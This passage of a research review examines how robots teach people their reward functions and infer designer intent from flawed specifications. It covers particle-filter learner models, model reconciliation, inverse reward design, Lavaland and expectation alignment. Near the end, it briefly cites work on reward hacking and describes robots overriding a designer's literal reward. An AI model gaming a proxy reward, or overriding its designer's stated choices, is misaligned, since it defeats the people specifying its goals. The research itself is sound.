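| Accuracy with examples for inferrers | 33% | 37% |
| Accuracy expected from guessing | 25% | 20% |

The choice of examples made a significant difference only in the HIV task, where nearly everyone whose method was clear had imitated the examples. In the grid task, people who described inferring a reward predicted 66% of the actions, compared with 27% for those who described imitating. These groups had only 20 and 11 members, and stronger participants may have been more likely to infer a reward. Most people's descriptions of their method in the grid task were too vague to classify.

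A third yard would distinguish inferrers from imitators. Suppose a single patch of mud lies against a wall, so that the detour takes four actions. An inferrer who has seen the first two yards knows that the penalty for mud is between 2 and 4, and predicts the straight path. An imitator may notice that there is one patch, as in the first yard, and predict a detour. A robot could ask someone to predict the path in a yard like this to find out how they reason before it plans a lesson.

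Some participants fitted neither description. Several thought the agent on the coloured grid was heading for the centre of the screen, despite instructions that only colour mattered. A learner model that includes only rewards for colours cannot represent this belief.

### Each demonstration as a limit on the reward

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) assume that people infer reward functions from demonstrations, but they update their model of each person using that person's answers. They build on the behaviour equivalence class of a demonstration, the set of all reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. A person who reasons perfectly but has seen only that demonstration cannot tell these reward functions apart.

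To calculate the class, the program compares the robot's path with a path that somebody might have expected instead. Let $\mu_{\text{robot}}$ and $\mu_{\text{expected}}$ count how often each path triggers each feature. The robot chose its path, so that path must earn at least as much:

$$w^\top(\mu_{\text{robot}} - \mu_{\text{expected}}) \ge 0.$$

For the delivery robot, $w_m$ is the weight for crossing mud and $w_a$ is the weight for taking an action. Both are negative because they are penalties.

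In the first yard, the robot takes a detour that crosses mud one time fewer than the straight path but needs two more actions. This gives $-w_m + 2w_a \ge 0$, or $w_m \le 2w_a$. If $w_a = -1$, then $w_m \le -2$.

In the second yard, the robot goes straight. This route crosses mud one more time than the detour but takes four fewer actions, which gives $w_m - 4w_a \ge 0$, or $w_m \ge 4w_a$. The penalty for mud is therefore at most 4.

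Each inequality limits the possible weights to one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. The full task in the paper has a third feature, a reward of 3.5 for recharging the battery, so the boundaries there are planes. Doubling all the weights would not change the robot's behaviour, so Lee and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights, which places every possible belief on the surface of a sphere.

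As in the 2022 study, the program looks for a demonstration that contradicts a path the person might expect. It also tries to add only one new limit at a time, so that the demonstration is neither obvious nor baffling.

### Tracking one person's beliefs

Half-spaces alone cannot account for a person who misunderstands or forgets. An earlier workshop paper, *Closed-loop Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2023), points out that a wrong answer can imply the exact opposite of a limit the robot thought it had taught. If the second yard taught that mud costs at most 4, and the person then predicts a four-action detour in a similar yard, their answer implies a cost of at least 4. Only a cost of exactly 4 satisfies both limits, and the person is unlikely to believe that.

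They therefore switched to a particle filter, a method also used to track a robot's position. Each particle is one belief the person might hold, with a weight that reflects how plausible it is. Each new limit multiplies every weight by a factor. This factor is the same for all particles on the right side of the limit, and on the wrong side it shrinks exponentially with distance from the limit. A belief that conflicts with a demonstration becomes less plausible but can become more plausible again later.

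The table applies a simplified version to the delivery robot, starting from the same 60%, 20% and 20% as before. A belief on the right side of a limit keeps its weight, while the weight of one on the wrong side is divided by $e^{2}$ (about 7.4) for each unit of distance from the limit. The weights in each row are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Event | Limit | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
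|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Robot makes a two-action detour | At least 2 | 17% | 42% | 42% |
| Robot refuses a four-action detour | At most 4 | 26% | 65% | 9% |
| Person wrongly predicts a four-action detour | At least 4 | 0.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Robot again refuses a four-action detour | At most 4 | 0.7% | 88% | 12% |

After two demonstrations, the robot estimates that the person has probably understood. The person's wrong answer then leaves the robot equally unsure whether they believe the value is 3 or 5. Showing the first yard again would not help, because the person would expect a detour there under either belief. The robot should instead refuse another four-action detour, which raises its probability that the person believes the true value to 88%.

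The filter treats demonstrations and answers the same way, although they are different kinds of evidence. An answer shows what the person believes at that moment, whereas the update after a demonstration only predicts what they learned from it. If the person was looking elsewhere, the prediction is wrong until a test corrects it.

When only a few particles remain plausible, none may be near the person's real belief. The program therefore redraws the particles from time to time, favouring the plausible ones and adding small random changes. If an answer makes nearly every particle implausible, the program scatters new ones across the side of the limit that fits the answer.

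### Closed-loop teaching

The filter is part of what Lee and colleagues call closed-loop teaching. They suspected that the lessons in their 2022 study moved past the early concepts too quickly, because participants had done worse on the easy questions. In the new version, each lesson covers a few related limits, such as the lower and upper limits on the cost of mud.

1. The program shows demonstrations of those limits, one new limit at a time.
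2. The person takes a diagnostic test, predicting the robot's path in a yard that looks different from the demonstrations and contains distracting clutter.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program shows the correct path, updates the filter and works out which limit the person missed.
4. The program then shows a simple demonstration of that limit, followed by another test.
5. If the person fails again, they get only further tests and corrections until they answer correctly. The next lesson then begins.

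The tests are also part of the teaching. Psychologists have found that people learn more when they spend part of their study time being tested, a result called the testing effect.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 206 people online and excluded two, which left 68 in each of three groups. The open group saw only demonstrations, which the program had chosen in advance. The partial group also took diagnostic tests and saw the correct answers, and the full group went through all five steps. Everyone learned the delivery task and a harder one in which the robot could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for moving. They knew the features from the start and had to work out the weights. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group, 11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task.

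Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's path in six new environments per task. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward a participant's path would earn than the best path.

| Group | Both tasks | Skateboard task |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Partial | 0.29 | About 0.40 |
| Full | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The partial group's figure for the skateboard task is calculated from the paper's reported averages. Full teaching reduced regret by 43% compared with open teaching (p = 0.027). Nearly all of this reduction came from the skateboard task. On the delivery task, the averages imply a regret of about 0.15 with full teaching and 0.22 with open teaching. The paper gives no standardised effect size, but its F statistic implies that the teaching method accounted for roughly 3.5% of the variation between participants. This is a small effect, because people within each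 group differed a great deal.

The groups did not differ significantly in how attentive participants said they were, how much they thought each interaction had helped, or how well they felt they understood the robot (p = 0.41 for the last). Usability ratings did not differ overall either, but on the skateboard task the partial group rated the teaching as less usable than the open group did (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Some participants in the partial group wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion, and it may well be frustrating to be told you are wrong without further help.

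The result supports the teaching method as a whole better than it supports the particle filter. The filter matters most when the program picks remedial demonstrations and tests, which only the full group received, and that group did not do significantly better than the partial group. Isolating the filter's effect would require another group with the same schedule of tests and remedial demonstrations, but with demonstrations chosen without a learner model. The groups may also have received different amounts of teaching despite their equal medians, because people in the full group who kept failing got extra tests.

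Even so, this study covers more of the loop than most. It tests the learner model, the choice of what to show and the person's conceptual model together, with information flowing in both directions. It doesn't test revision, because participants learned a fixed reward and had no reason to want a different one.

### Correcting a belief in words

The delivery robot corrects people by acting. A robot that plans with explicit facts could simply state what they have got wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues developed this idea under the name model reconciliation. The robot compares its own model of the task with its estimate of the person's model, $\hat M$, and searches for the smallest set of corrections $E$ that makes its plan $\pi$ the best one in the person's eyes:

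$$\min_E |E| \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ is optimal in } \hat M + E.$$

The cup example shows why the smallest set is useful. In round 2, the arm goes round the whole table at a cost of 16. The person thinks the penalty applies only above the laptop, so they expect the arm to detour round the laptop, which they think would cost 10, and its actual route looks wasteful. The two models may also differ on the height of the shelf or the weight of the cup, but these differences don't affect the choice of route, so the robot needs to state only one fact, that the table counts as an object. With that correction, the detour round the laptop costs 50 and the long route makes sense. The person also learns what to change in the specification, which they couldn't have learned by watching the arm in the original scene.

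Finding $E$ requires a good estimate of the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) objects that many such methods assume that this model is known. That is unrealistic for a robot that assists people at home, because they would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. The paper proposes using a language model to predict where the person's model differs from the robot's, based on the person's question and the robot's records of objects and places.

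A second difficulty is that the standard method corrects only the person. In the cup example, the person is mistaken about what the robot counts as an object, but the robot's definition is what should change. An explanation that makes a plan look optimal could even persuade someone to accept a bad specification. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a two-way version because they expect neither side to start with a complete model. A conversation begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not expect. A language model processes what the person says, and either side's model can change. The person with the cup could answer that tables don't count, and the robot would update its list.

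The two-way proposal is closer to the full loop than one-way explanation because it includes a simple kind of revision. Both need a robot whose knowledge consists of separate facts, which Moorman and colleagues write in a standard language for planning problems. A policy stored in a neural network contains no such list of facts, and a description written for it afterwards could be wrong.

### When the learner model is wrong

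A robot with a wrong model of what a person has understood may show them things they already know, or misidentify the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer. It may also misjudge how much the person is trying to tell it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this last problem in the reverse setting, where the robot learns a reward from a person's behaviour.

A literal person simply does the task well, while a pedagogic person acts so as to teach the robot. A literal robot assumes that the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass and starts out considering both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees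 someone take the pavement, a literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3, but a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. If the person was in fact literal, grass may still be allowed, but no later evidence can raise the pedagogic robot's probability above zero.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds whenever a person and a robot share the same payoff. The four combinations then rank as follows, from best to worst, although neighbouring ones can tie.

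| Person | Robot | Why the payoff is at least as high as in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | A pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person |
| Pedagogic | Literal | A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would |
| Literal | Literal | A literal robot is by definition the best response to a literal person |
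| Literal | Pedagogic | – |

The worst combination is therefore a literal person with a robot that reads lessons into everything they do.

Milli and Dragan also tested the four combinations on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment, in which some participants had been asked to teach and others only to score points. The pedagogic robot did badly with literal people, as expected from the proof. Surprisingly, it did no better than the literal robot even with people who were trying to teach. Only 70% of those people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulation, this mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which should still have beaten the literal robot. People must therefore have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan could not identify.

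The same proof applies only loosely when the robot teaches and the person learns, because it requires the learner to respond in the best possible way, and people often don't. The worst case is a person who looks for lessons in behaviour that the robot did not choose for teaching. An owner who sees the delivery robot drive past ten dry yards might conclude that mud never matters, assuming the robot would otherwise have shown them a muddy yard. A robot could reduce this risk by announcing when it is demonstrating and when it is only working.

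One remedy is to predict people more accurately. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) learn how people update their beliefs from recordings of people getting used to a robot, instead of assuming that they follow Bayes' rule. They fit a function that takes a person's initial beliefs and everything the person has done and seen since, and returns the person's current beliefs. In a user study, a seven-joint robot arm used such a model to help people get better at controlling it remotely. The study therefore tested a model of what people learn about how the arm moves, not about its reward. The learned rule also applies only to the task in which the recordings were made.

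However, a model that predicts a person's behaviour better is not always better for inferring what caused it. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two models of a person and nine observations. The first model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that the second does. But when the robot uses each model to infer the causes of the behaviour, the true causes get a probability of 1/8 under the first model and 4/27, which is higher, under the second. Similarly, a learner model that predicts test answers better may be worse at identifying the belief behind them.

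More prediction also can't add a belief that the model can't express. Huang et al. and Lee et al. both assume that the person already knows which features matter and is unsure only of their weights. If the owner thinks the robot avoids shade rather than mud, no particle represents that belief, and scattering new particles over the same sphere won't create one. The filter would probably reset repeatedly as the owner's answers contradicted it. A designer could treat repeated resets as a warning that the list of features is incomplete, although nobody appears to have tested this.

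### Measuring the mismatch directly

A robot can also skip the detailed model of beliefs and ask people what they are trying to do. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle similar to Sudoku. In each round, a participant showed the robot three tokens and typed in a few words what they meant to teach. A language model matched those words to a list of concepts, such as "unique colours", and the program compared them with what the robot had actually learned:

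$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{learned concepts that the person intended}}{\text{all concepts learned in that round}}.$$

A score of 0 means a perfect match. If the robot learned nothing, the score is 1.

The printed formula contradicts one of the paper's own examples. A participant wants to teach different shapes and different colours, but the robot learns only about colours. The paper gives this a score of 0.5, but the formula gives 0 because the only concept the robot learned was one the person intended. Dividing by the number of intended concepts would give 0.5. As printed, the formula ignores anything the person tried to teach that the robot didn't learn.

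The study had 150 participants in three equal groups. Those who got feedback based on the score taught the robot 10.5 of 13 concepts on average, compared with 9.5 for those told only whether the robot had learned something and 8.9 for those without feedback. The advantage over no feedback was clear (p = 0.003), but the advantage over simple feedback is much less certain. It was significant only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10.

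Participants with the new feedback did not feel they understood the robot better. They gave an average of 2.1 out of 5 when asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learns, compared with 2.2 and 2.3 in the other groups. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback helped mainly by not rewarding accidental successes. In Lee and colleagues' study, too, performance improved without a change in how well people felt they understood. A robot therefore can't rely on asking people whether they understand it and needs to test their predictions.

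This experiment measures a person's understanding of how a robot learns, while they teach it. The person does not inspect a policy or rewrite a specification, but the same question could be useful after a revision. For example, someone who raises the penalty for mud could state what they expect to change, and the robot could compare this with what did change.

### Training people to fit the model

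The opposite remedy is to keep the model fixed and change how people respond. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They worked with preferences, where a person says which of two short clips of behaviour is better. To infer a reward from the answers, the robot has to assume something about how people choose.

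Two common assumptions can lead to opposite answers. In one of the paper's tasks, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts five moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
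| Reward within the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Best possible reward after the clip | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 41 | 45 |
| Regret compared with the best total of 45 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who compares the rewards within each clip prefers A, and someone who compares the quality of the decisions prefers B. If the robot assumes the person is comparing rewards when they are comparing decisions, it may conclude from a preference for B that coins are bad.

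Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of getting people to conform to a chosen assumption. Showing them the relevant quantity for each clip worked well, but this requires knowing the reward that the robot is supposed to be learning, so it is only a proof of concept. Training people to apply the assumption also worked well in the task they had trained on, but in a new task they did not conform to one of the assumptions at all, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question was the easiest change, and it helped with some assumptions in some settings.

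The aim is to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. Researchers can check this in an experiment because they give participants the reward. In ordinary use, nobody has the true reward for comparison, and a person who has learned to answer in the expected way might stop mentioning things that the robot's model leaves out. The study tests only how information passes from the person to the robot, and its participants did not inspect a learned policy or revise a specification.

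A similar lesson might make learner models more accurate. Before showing any yards, the delivery robot could explain that it adds up penalties along each route and takes the route with the lowest total. People who would otherwise have imitated the routes might then infer the penalties from them, as the learner model assumes. Lee and colleagues already told participants which features mattered, but did not compare them with people who had to guess.

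## How the robot infers intent from a flawed specification

If the delivery robot's owner keeps having to raise the penalty for mud, the robot could reduce the number of revisions by treating the written penalty as evidence of what the owner wants. Booth left this problem open in *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* and cited two earlier approaches, inverse reward design and assisted robust reward design.

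### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works on the lawns and paths she has in mind, but it omits lava because she does not expect any. A robot that follows the reward literally will therefore drive through lava to save a few steps.

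Their solution is to interpret the reward together with the environment Alice wrote it for. In an environment without lava, a reward that penalises lava produces the same behaviour as one that ignores it. Alice had no reason to prefer one to the other, so the robot can't infer from her choice how she feels about lava.

Let $w$ be the weights Alice intends, $\tilde w$ the weights she writes, and $\tilde E$ the environment she has in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that produce good behaviour in $\tilde E$, judged by what she really wants:

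$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde E) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}.$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature, such as steps on grass, the robot accumulates on average when it follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde E$. The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$ therefore measures how well that behaviour serves Alice's intent. The number $\beta$ describes how reliable a designer she is. At 0 she writes weights at random, and as $\beta$ grows she makes fewer costly mistakes. $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of everything she might have written add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the robot's posterior belief about her intent is

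$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde E) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\; P(w).$$

A small invented example shows what this does. Every step costs 1, and lava costs either 0 or 10 on top. Alice writes 0. If her environment contained no lava, both rewards lead to the same route there, so she would write 0 half the time whichever value she intended. The likelihoods are equal, and the posterior is the same as the prior. A robot that started with even odds still has even odds when it meets lava for the first time:

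| Route | Total if lava costs 0 | Total if lava costs 10 | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across one square of lava, 5 steps | −5 | −15 | −10 |
| Round the lava, 9 steps | −9 | −9 | −9 |

Going round is better on average. Asking Alice first is better still, because the robot can then take the right route in either case, for an average of −7. Asking is worthwhile if the trouble to her counts for less than two steps.

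The inference changes if Alice had this same patch of lava in front of her when she wrote 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, a designer who wants no penalty for lava writes 0 about 88% of the time, and one who wants a penalty of 10 writes 0 by mistake about 5% of the time. The probability that Alice wants a penalty of 10 therefore falls from 50% to 5%, and the robot can reasonably drive across the lava.

### Computing the posterior and acting on it

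In the example, $Z(w)$ has two terms, but a real designer could write any combination of weights. The robot has to solve a planning problem for each combination to find out what behaviour it would produce. The robot can't leave $Z(w)$ out, because a candidate reward that gives high scores to everything would then always look like the best explanation.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards, plans with each and adds up the results. The other sums over paths through the environment instead of over rewards. This amounts to pretending Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

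The robot must also decide how to act on an uncertain reward. Maximising the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. If the robot gave only a 20% chance to lava carrying a penalty of 10, crossing would have an average reward of −7 and the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample rewards from the posterior and choose the path whose worst total across the sample is highest. In this example, that path goes round the lava.

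Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every path's features can change which path has the best worst case, even though it never changes which has the best average. One solution is to measure every path against staying at the start. The robot then tends to stay put when the sampled rewards give very different totals.

The tests of inverse reward design used a simulated gridworld called Lavaland. The design environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test environment was lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava, which had not mattered when the reward was designed. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in the design environment, but on lava one gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The hardest versions had no lava feature, only 50 numbers per square whose typical values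 depended on the terrain. In every version, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The advantage was smaller when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and sometimes labelled it as the target.

No designer took part in the experiments. The researchers drew the written reward at random in the simpler versions and chose it themselves in the harder ones. The experiments therefore test whether a robot can infer intent and act cautiously on it if designers behave as the formula assumes, but not whether designers do behave that way. Nobody inspected the robot's behaviour or revised the reward.

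A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that it would be better to use the posterior to ask the designer follow-up questions than to avoid everything unfamiliar.

### Choosing the next environment

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) added such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. Their program has the designer choose the best of a set of reward functions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains that the program picks the set expected to produce the most informative answer, and that the designer judges the rewards by how they perform in the training environment. The method did substantially better than inverse reward design in test environments. But if Alice's training environment has no lava, she can't distinguish rewards that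 differ only in their lava penalty, however many she compares.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, change the environment instead. The robot proposes a new situation, the designer looks at what the current reward produces there and rewrites the reward, and the robot updates its belief about the intended weights with the same likelihood as before. The robot chooses the environment $E$ with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty,

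$$f(E) = H\big[w \mid \text{designs so far}\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[H\big[w \mid \text{designs so far and a new design for } E\big]\Big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the belief is. For the lava example with even odds and $\beta = 0.5$, the rule gives the following values.

| Proposed environment | Route if Alice writes 0 | Route if Alice writes 10 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
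| No lava | Straight | Straight | 0 bits |
| Lava, 4 extra steps to go round | Across | Round | 0.6 bits |
| Lava, 12 extra steps to go round | Across | Across | 0 bits |

In the last environment, crossing is the better route whichever value Alice writes, so the robot would learn nothing from her answer, even though this environment looks the most dangerous.

He and Dragan represent the belief by 500 sampled sets of weights and score 64 randomly chosen environments in each round, which requires solving 32,000 planning problems. Their simulator solved these in batches, and a proposal took four minutes on a small cloud server. Solving them one at a time would take about three and a half hours at the speed they report. He and Dragan save further computation by assuming, when scoring an environment, that the designer would write exactly the intended weights, and by looking only one round ahead.

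The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway containing two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward has six weights, for speed, control effort, lane position and distance from cars, cones and the edges of the road. The researchers had about 274,000 environments available for design and evaluated the results in a separate set with the cars in a narrower range of positions.

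They used simulated designers to compare their rule with choosing environments at random and with choosing the hardest ones, where cars and cones start closest to the robot's car. Their rule led to significantly better driving than either (p < 0.05). The average of the robot's belief about the reward also performed better than the reward the simulated designer had written, so the robot had learned more from the sequence of flawed rewards than the latest one contained. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road on which the current reward led the car to crash.

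Fourteen robotics experts, all from He and Dragan's institution, then designed rewards over video calls. They had ten minutes to get used to the features and worked through four rounds with each method. He and Dragan count 36 designs in total, and if that covers everyone, each expert wrote only two or three. There was no true reward to compare with, so He and Dragan counted how often the car broke seven rules, such as leaving the road or braking too hard. The car broke the fewest rules on average when its reward was designed with the new method, but they report no significance test.

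The experts also rated the car's behaviour in each proposed environment. In several of the worst-rated environments, the car broke none of the seven rules but, for instance, narrowly missed another car. A failure search that ignores intent and looks only for broken rules would have overlooked these environments.

This study comes closer to the whole loop than any other described so far, because a person writes a specification, the robot picks a counterexample environment, and the person inspects the behaviour and revises the specification. The loop is still incomplete because the car used a planner, not a learned policy that could depart from the specification, and because the robot modelled what the experts wanted but not what they believed about the car. The study also compared two ways of choosing environments with each other, so it does not show how much better either is than letting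 designers work alone.

### Discriminating examples in software

Software engineers have a similar problem with logical specifications. Alloy is a language for describing a system by constraints, and its analyser generates examples that satisfy them. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) uses the term "bad instance" for an example that satisfies the written constraints but not the ones the author intended. A bad instance shows that the specification is too loose. A specification that is too strict is harder to detect this way, because the intended cases it excludes never appear.

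*Debugging Relational Declarative Models with Discriminating Examples* (Montaghami, 2017), a University of Waterloo dissertation, covers both kinds of error. The program it describes generates a hypothesis about what the engineer meant and searches for a discriminating example, which satisfies either the written model or the hypothesis but not both. The engineer only has to say whether the example should be allowed.

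Suppose the written rule for a robot arm is that the cup must never pass above an object, and the program's hypothesis is that it must never pass above an electronic device. A path over a bare table breaks the rule but satisfies the hypothesis, so if the person accepts that path, the rule is too strict. If the written rule instead mentions only laptops, a path over a phone satisfies the rule but breaks the hypothesis, and a person who rejects that path learns that the rule is too loose.

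The quality of the examples depends on the quality of the hypotheses. Montaghami uses three kinds of hypothesis: the engineer made a mistake close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden cases, the written model is stronger than intended, or it is weaker than intended. In *Pattern-based debugging of declarative models*, Montaghami and Rayside (2015) draw these hypotheses from a library of patterns prepared in advance. Margaux, a tool described in *A Pattern-based declarative model debugger*, applies such patterns by altering a copy of the engineer's model.

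The dissertation's case study is an Alloy model of the Dining Philosophers problem, a standard exercise about processes that share resources. Alloy experts wrote the model, which came with the software for several years. Other researchers had found a bug in it, but nobody had published a fix. Montaghami uses discriminating examples to work towards a repair. The case study tests how an engineer inspects and revises a specification, but it involves no robot or learned policy.

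Interest in this problem has grown as language models have started to translate informal requirements into formal ones. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) evaluates such translations with tests from a programming contest site. For a task that searches a sorted list, one specification required every number to be larger than the last, so it rejected valid lists with duplicates. Another checked only the length of the list, so it accepted unsorted ones. The contest's tests represent the user's intent in this benchmark, but nothing does so outside a benchmark. Both *Intent Formalization* (2026) and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) conclude that only the user can judge whether a specification is right.

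### When the person is wrong about the robot

Alice's reward was right for the world she imagined. Mechergui and Sreedharan build a theory of misspecification on this idea in *Expectation Alignment* (2024), which develops their earlier account for planning problems, *Goal Alignment* (2023). In the theory, the person has expectations about which states the robot will visit and avoid, and their own model of what the robot can do and what its actions lead to. They accept a reward if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet their expectations. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's real situation fails to meet them.

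In Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example, a person mixes up two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person rewards pressing the left switch, thinking it is safe, and the robot ends up in the unsafe state. Rewarding the right switch would produce the result the person wants, but the person would reject that reward as wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that a single reward can't always satisfy the person in both the imagined and the real situation. They conclude that methods that look for one "true" reward, including inverse reward design, can't work in general.

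The example is weaker than it seems, because it allows rewards only for pressing the switches. If the person could reward reaching the safe state, they would expect the robot to press the left switch, and the robot would press the right one and still reach the state they wanted. The theorem remains correct under its own definitions, and the example shows why it is better to reward outcomes than the means of reaching them. Rewarding outcomes doesn't help with an outcome that the person thinks is impossible and therefore never mentions, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's case of a robot that jumps onto a table.

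Their algorithm recovers expectations from the reward in four steps.

1. It works out which policies would be optimal under the written reward in the person's model.
2. States that none of those policies visit are possibly forbidden, and states that all of them visit are possible goals.
3. It looks for a policy in the robot's real situation that avoids every possibly forbidden state and reaches every possible goal.
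4. If there is none, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict ("Do I need to avoid this?"), updates the lists and tries again.

A robot may be able to use a moving walkway that the person doesn't know about. The person doesn't expect any route to cross the walkway, so the algorithm treats its squares as possibly forbidden. If the robot can't do the task without them, it checks before using them. The algorithm doesn't infer goals and prohibitions directly from high and low rewards, because people also reward intermediate steps.

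In five kinds of gridworld, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. The highest average was for a grid with 121 squares. A comparison method labelled "IRD" violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This is weak evidence about inverse reward design, because the method doesn't compute the posterior. It gives high rewards to possible goals and low ones to possibly forbidden states, and it can't ask questions.

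Mechergui and Sreedharan say their method never violates an expectation. That guarantee assumes that the robot knows the person's model exactly and that the person plans perfectly and answers correctly. In the experiments, the answers came from the program's own record of the expectations. The printed constraint for goal states requires the robot to visit them at least zero times, which every policy does, so a working version must use a positive minimum. The study tests the inference of intent together with a given learner model, all in simulation.

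The second round with the cup was similar. The penalty was right for the arm the person imagined, which didn't count tables as objects. A robot that knew only the design environment would have taken the reward as good evidence that the person wanted to keep cups off tables. To infer the person's intent correctly, it also needed to know what they believed about the arm.

### Designers whose errors follow a pattern

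All methods based on inverse reward design assume that the written reward produces fairly good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. The Hungry Thirsty study contradicts this, since the experts' rewards often failed in those situations, mostly because of the same kind of mistake.

P23's agent waits at the water when the food is in the opposite corner. A robot that took this placement as the design environment would conclude that P23 wanted an agent that is never thirsty and didn't much care about hunger. It would not be misled in this way if it took only the adjacent corners, where the same reward works. Since the reward was meant to work in all 12 placements, a robot could reasonably have assumed that P23 had all of them in mind. To avoid this mistake, it would have needed to know which placements P23 had actually checked.

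Lowering $\beta$ makes the robot give less weight to the written reward, so its belief stays closer to the prior and it acts more cautiously and asks more questions. He and Dragan's simulations are somewhat reassuring, because their simulated designers made more random errors than the robot assumed. But $\beta$ describes only how large errors tend to be, so it can't represent a designer's tendency to score states by how good they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose modelling systematic biases and studying real designers.

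Another response is to make the designer's task easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people used sliders to set either one reward that worked across several gridworlds or a separate reward for each. A program then combined the separate rewards using a method based on inverse reward design. Separate rewards led to lower regret (p < 0.01) and took less time (p = 0.04), and people rated the process as much easier (5.49 on average, against 2.35). The inference method also improved the rewards that people had written for all the gridworlds at once. This is direct evidence that the approach can help with rewards written by real people, at least when they can see each environment in full. The study tested specification and the inference of intent, but not inspection of a learned policy.

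A third option relies less on the designer's skill at writing rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a person's written reward and trains a policy on it. The person compares this policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. The program, rather than the person, then revises the reward, lowering it only for steps where it was wrongly high. This suits faults such as a small bonus that an agent can collect for ever. It suits $R_2$ less well, since the steps above the bare table were rewarded too little.

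### Intentions outside the hypothesis set

As with learner models, the robot can't infer anything that its hypotheses leave out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of those three numbers probably can't express "avoid lava", so no posterior over the weights will contain Alice's intent.

He and Dragan let the designer add a feature during the process. The robot then repeats the inference over every reward it has received, using the longer list of weights. The robot can't suggest the feature itself, so this depends on the designer noticing that something is missing. The proposed edge cases give them more chances to notice.

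*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the set of all rewards that remain sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of listing hypotheses one by one. This set is much broader than a few weights, but someone still has to decide how strong the correlation is. A reward that leaves out a rare disaster may also correlate well with intent until the disaster happens.

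### Overriding a person who meant it

Alice may have written 0 for lava because her robot is fireproof. If her design environment had no lava, the robot can't tell whether she meant the 0 or forgot about lava, so it will take a longer route around the lava even though she doesn't want it to.

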